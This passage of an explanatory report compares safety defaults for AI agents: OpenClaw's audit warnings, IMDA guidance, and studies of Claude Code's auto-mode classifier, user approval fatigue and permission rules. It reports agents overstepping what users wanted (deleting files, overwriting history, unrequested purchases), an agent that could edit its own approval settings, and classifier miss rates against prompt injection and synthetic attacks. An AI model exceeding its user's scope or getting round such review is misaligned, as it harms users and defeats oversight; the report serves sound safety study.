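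Adding "--fix" repairs some problems automatically. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists about 120 checks, of which only 15 have an automatic repair, and all 15 concern who can read or change certain files. According to the guide, the command can also limit group chats that were open to anyone. The command never turns on the sandbox or approval prompts. This is understandable, because either change could break an installation that the owner relies on, but it leaves the most consequential settings to the user.

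The warnings about those settings are also easy to dismiss. The audit can warn that commands run on the host without restrictions, but a user who looks up the warning in the guide learns that this is "the chosen default" and not proof of a bug.

No check on the list simply reports that the sandbox is off. One warns people who configured a container but forgot to turn it on. Another can raise a critical alarm when a small model, which is easier to manipulate, has risky tools and no sandbox.

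Parvez Mohammed apparently triggered the second alarm in an October test with a small model on a Mac mini. According to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), another AI-written summary, the audit issued a critical warning that the sandbox was off while the agent had web access. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace, though it refused one request to create a file there. A larger model might not have set off the same alarm, even though the files would have been just as easy to reach.

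Warnings are useful for problems that no default can prevent because the problems depend on what the user does after installation. For example, the audit can detect that someone has put OpenClaw's folder in iCloud or Dropbox, chosen a short password or used one token for two purposes.

A default sandbox would reach many more people than a warning, which helps only those who run the audit and act on it. OpenClaw had already replaced the audit's login warning with a compulsory login in January.

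### Official guidance

Governments mostly repeated the community's advice, with more detail for companies. IMDA's case study, published on 14 May, draws on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Microsoft, Tencent and Grab. It recommends a dedicated device or cloud server, separate accounts for the agent, narrow permissions, trusted skills and frequent updates. OpenClaw users had been giving each other all of this advice since the winter. The case study leaves out spending limits, one of the oldest community rules.

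IMDA's advice on enforcing approval is more careful than most forum advice. It warns that instructions in a prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten", as Summer Yue's instruction apparently was, and prefers controls outside the model. It also tells users to test these controls. A user can ask the agent to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. The test takes a few minutes and could reveal a broken safeguard before any files are lost.

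IMDA wants safeguards kept where the agent can't change them. OpenClaw's settings tool blocks the agent from loosening its own approval rules, but an agent with unrestricted commands on the host could probably edit the settings file directly. NemoClaw addresses this by locking the settings folder.

Some of the guidance is less convincing. IMDA warns that virtual machines and containers share the host's core software, which is true of containers but not normally of virtual machines. It also advises against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods, especially with powerful permissions. This is sensible, but it rules out much of the overnight work people want an assistant to do.

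China went further with its March restrictions on state bodies and banks, though these don't control what employees install at home. That month it also published security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers, which IMDA lists among its references.

IMDA's recommendations are voluntary, and a company can follow them much more easily than a hobbyist can. A company can ask its security team to send all of the agent's traffic through a filter and keep the real keys in a separate vault. Someone with one Mac mini would have to build this alone, and is more likely to keep OpenClaw's default settings.

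## March to November 2026: automatic review replaces the user's approval by default

OpenClaw's developers left isolation to its users, but Anthropic changed one of the most important defaults in Claude Code, its coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. After that, new sessions on several plans started by default in auto mode, in which a classifier model, instead of the user, decides whether each action may run. Anthropic tested both arrangements, and its results are the closest available measurement of how users' vigilance compares with a developer's default.

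Comparable figures for OpenClaw would be hard to collect. Anthropic runs the service behind Claude Code and can count how often people approve a request. An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer and may use a model from any of several companies, so no single company sees all users' approvals. A default installation also has few approvals to count, because it runs commands on the host without requiring approval.

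### From preview to default

Auto mode appeared in late March as a research preview for Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a safer alternative to --dangerously-skip-permissions but still recommended an isolated environment. Auto mode reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) added it as an option for Claude users on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

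On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. By late November, according to Claude Code's documentation, up-to-date copies started in auto mode on every plan, at least in a terminal or VS Code. Sessions still started with manual approval when run from scripts or in organizations with Anthropic's settings for health data. Anyone who had already chosen another starting mode kept it, though Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt to switch.

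Auto mode allows most file reads without review. It also allows most edits inside the project folder, which users can check afterward with version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project mostly go to a classifier for review. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages the agent has read, which makes it harder for a prompt injection to reach the classifier.

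When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", it blocks uploads of code until the user lifts the limit. But compaction can remove such a message, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction. The documentation recommends a deny rule for anything that must not happen, since deny rules apply in every mode.

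A few actions have separate rules. For example, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve a command it recognizes as deleting the user's home folder, even when the user has otherwise turned approval off, though the user can turn off this check too. A command like this emptied a user's Mac in 2025.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic gives no sample size for either number.

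A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 98 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. Newer models may also have made fewer requests that users wanted to refuse, which could explain the rise without any change in how closely people read the requests.

Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts a task. This shows that users can push back, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and few people have a preference about a command that lists files.

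The settings people changed are better evidence that the approval prompts bothered them. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which in practice let it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval completely off.

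These choices also affect the approval rate, because people tend to pre-approve the commands they see most often. The remaining prompts should therefore be less routine than average, but users still approved nearly all of them.

Auto mode partly reverses such choices by suspending the broadest rules until the user leaves it. Someone who allowed every Python program months ago, and may have forgotten, gets a check on those programs again without changing anything.

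### A dangerous command in an ordinary prompt

To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

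The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier evaluated the same commands the testers saw, so the gap can't come from different people choosing different modes. The table also shows that the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

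Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. If an agent asks for approval every two minutes, its user reaches 50 prompts in an hour and 40 minutes.

The 13.6% figure may understate how often people would refuse such commands on their own computers. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to refuse. But people are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Even if real users refused three times as often as these testers, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

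A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on this test, so the rate of false alarms matters too. In a March test by Anthropic, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees. That rate is low enough for people to leave the classifier on, whereas they often turned permission prompts off.

### Harder cases for the classifier

Clearly dangerous commands that nobody requested are fairly easy to recognize, but it is harder to judge when an agent that is trying to help has gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic's March tests included 52 real actions that overreached in this way, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%.

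In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code wrongly approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions on a deliberately ambiguous set of tasks, mostly because the user had never stated the rule that the action broke.

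Auto mode's results against attackers are also mixed. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

In a separate prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with approval off, so auto mode had little left to stop. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to auto mode.

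Willison was unconvinced when the preview came out. He distrusts AI-based protections against prompt injection because they don't behave the same way every time, and he still wanted a sandbox by default. He also noticed that auto mode let the agent install a project's listed dependencies without asking, so the agent could install a malicious update to one of them. Such an attack had hit LiteLLM, a widely used package, that morning.

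Anthropic's staff were much more confident. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying in a public conversation in July, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack." That sounds too strong, given the 7% that still got past the classifier in Apollo's test. Claude Code can run its sandbox and auto mode together, though, so users don't have to choose between them.

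### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with a 7 meaning something like deleting rows from a company's live database.

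Actions the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm of at least that severity in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only sessions that the safety system had already flagged as suspicious, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged. The flagging could also have biased the comparison between modes. For instance, if a blocked command was enough to get a session flagged, the auto mode group would include many sessions where nothing bad happened, and its rate of harm would look lower.

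Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. In March, Anthropic had told them that auto mode was not a substitute for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval for the work that could cause production-level harm.

In an invented example, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and 1% of the others, in either mode. If 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions touched live systems, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. The two groups would have to differ a great deal for self-selection to explain the whole gap, but a smaller difference could explain part of it.

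The bias might also understate auto mode's advantage, because people who choose it may give the agent longer tasks, with more chances for something to go wrong in each session. Only random assignment could settle this, and Anthropic doesn't describe any.

"Manual approval" is a loose term here too, because many users in that mode had already exempted whole classes of commands from approval. Comparing automatic review with manual mode as people actually use it is reasonable for choosing a default, but less useful to someone who reads every prompt. For high-stakes changes, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

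### How developers say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. Some chose more than one answer.

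Only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. About half should have refused it if everyone who reads carefully would spot such a command. Differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap, but people probably also overestimate how carefully they read.

About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it works only if the user notices that a request is unusual.

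A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." Horror stories about agents had made a third interviewee more cautious, so the stories users share may make others more careful even when the advice in them is wrong.

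Isolation also changed how people behaved. About 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment, and three interviewees paid less attention to requests there. This is a form of risk compensation, but it may be worthwhile if the environment does contain the damage.

About 62% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. These limits don't need a new decision each time, so they suit a deny rule better than a prompt that the user might approve in a hurry.

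These percentages come from volunteers whom Salerno and colleagues found through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media. More than half of those surveyed worked in Sweden or Brazil. The researchers relied on what people reported about themselves and did not observe their decisions.

### When users write the rules

Users could avoid both constant prompts and an automatic reviewer by writing their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases, tasks closer than coding to how people use OpenClaw. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25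 airport lounge pass.

One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

| Who decides | Participants | Prompts per person | Extra actions blocked | Extra actions approved when asked |
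|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, each time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, which refers some to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of extra actions, about 20 percentage points less than people who decided each time. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision, and these users usually agreed when the assistant asked. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at a prompt and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

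The difference between the rules group and the automatic review group was less certain, and it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. This doesn't seem to have caused the main result, because the rules group was still 25 points behind those who decided each time in the original random sample, though it had only 16 people then.

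Yan's experiment can't explain why people who wrote rules approved more. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risky decisions. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so feeling in control didn't indicate how much they had blocked.

Not all of the extra actions were harmful, and no real money or messages were involved. Everyone in the rules group who was asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and many travelers would want that call. But people in the rules group also approved actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, in 24 of the 56 cases where they were prompted about one.

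In Yan's study, making an agent ask first, as forum users often recommend, protected people only when they refused the extra actions. The model in the second group referred all seven of these to the user, along with three necessary ones, and participants approved nearly half of the seven. A reviewer that blocked these actions instead of asking, as Claude Code's normally does, would have stopped all seven but also held up the three necessary ones.

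### How far this applies to OpenClaw

OpenClaw's default is closest to Claude Code with approval turned off. OpenClaw also offers automatic review and a sandbox, but the user has to turn them on.

The earlier example had 100,000 installations and 2,000 expected incidents. If every user turned prompts on and caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions, they would prevent 272 incidents. If only 20% turned on a reviewer that caught 89%, they would prevent 356. If the same reviewer were on by default and 90% of users kept it, it would prevent about 1,600. These estimates hold only if all the incidents come from actions a reviewer could refuse, which leaves out malicious plugins and runaway bills, and if OpenClaw's reviewer is as good as Anthropic's, which nobody has shown.

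Much of Claude Code's classifier is specific to programming. Its rules cover production databases, cloud servers and changes to a project's history, and by default it treats the project the user is working on as trusted. An assistant that sorts email has to judge which messages its owner would miss, and a general rule against deleting things would make it useless for that job.

People may be better at judging everyday actions than shell commands. Participants in Yan's study who decided each time refused about 60% of the extra actions, far more than the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but Yan's participants read short, plain descriptions and answered only 18 prompts. An OpenClaw user asked a few clear questions a day, such as whether to make a dating profile, might do much better than 13.6%.

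Approval prompts are less useful when an agent works while its owner is asleep, because an agent that waits for an answer may not finish the job by morning. An automatic reviewer that blocks an action and lets the agent try something safer suits this work better, though it also makes people more comfortable leaving the agent alone. Anthropic reports that Nuro runs research agents overnight in Claude Code's auto mode.

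That extra freedom could offset some of the benefit. A reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous actions misses 11%, while the testers missed about 86%, so a user would have to expose the agent to almost eight times as many dangerous situations before auto mode left them worse off. With the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's harder cases, the figure is about five times, assuming people would do no better on those cases than the testers did. Someone who used to watch an agent for an hour and now lets it run all night could increase their exposure that much.

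Cost is another obstacle to making automatic review the default in OpenClaw. Each check uses extra tokens, and Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team subscribers for those tokens a week before it changed the default. OpenClaw's developers can't waive the charge for users who pay another company for their model, so automatic review by default would raise the bills those users already complain about.
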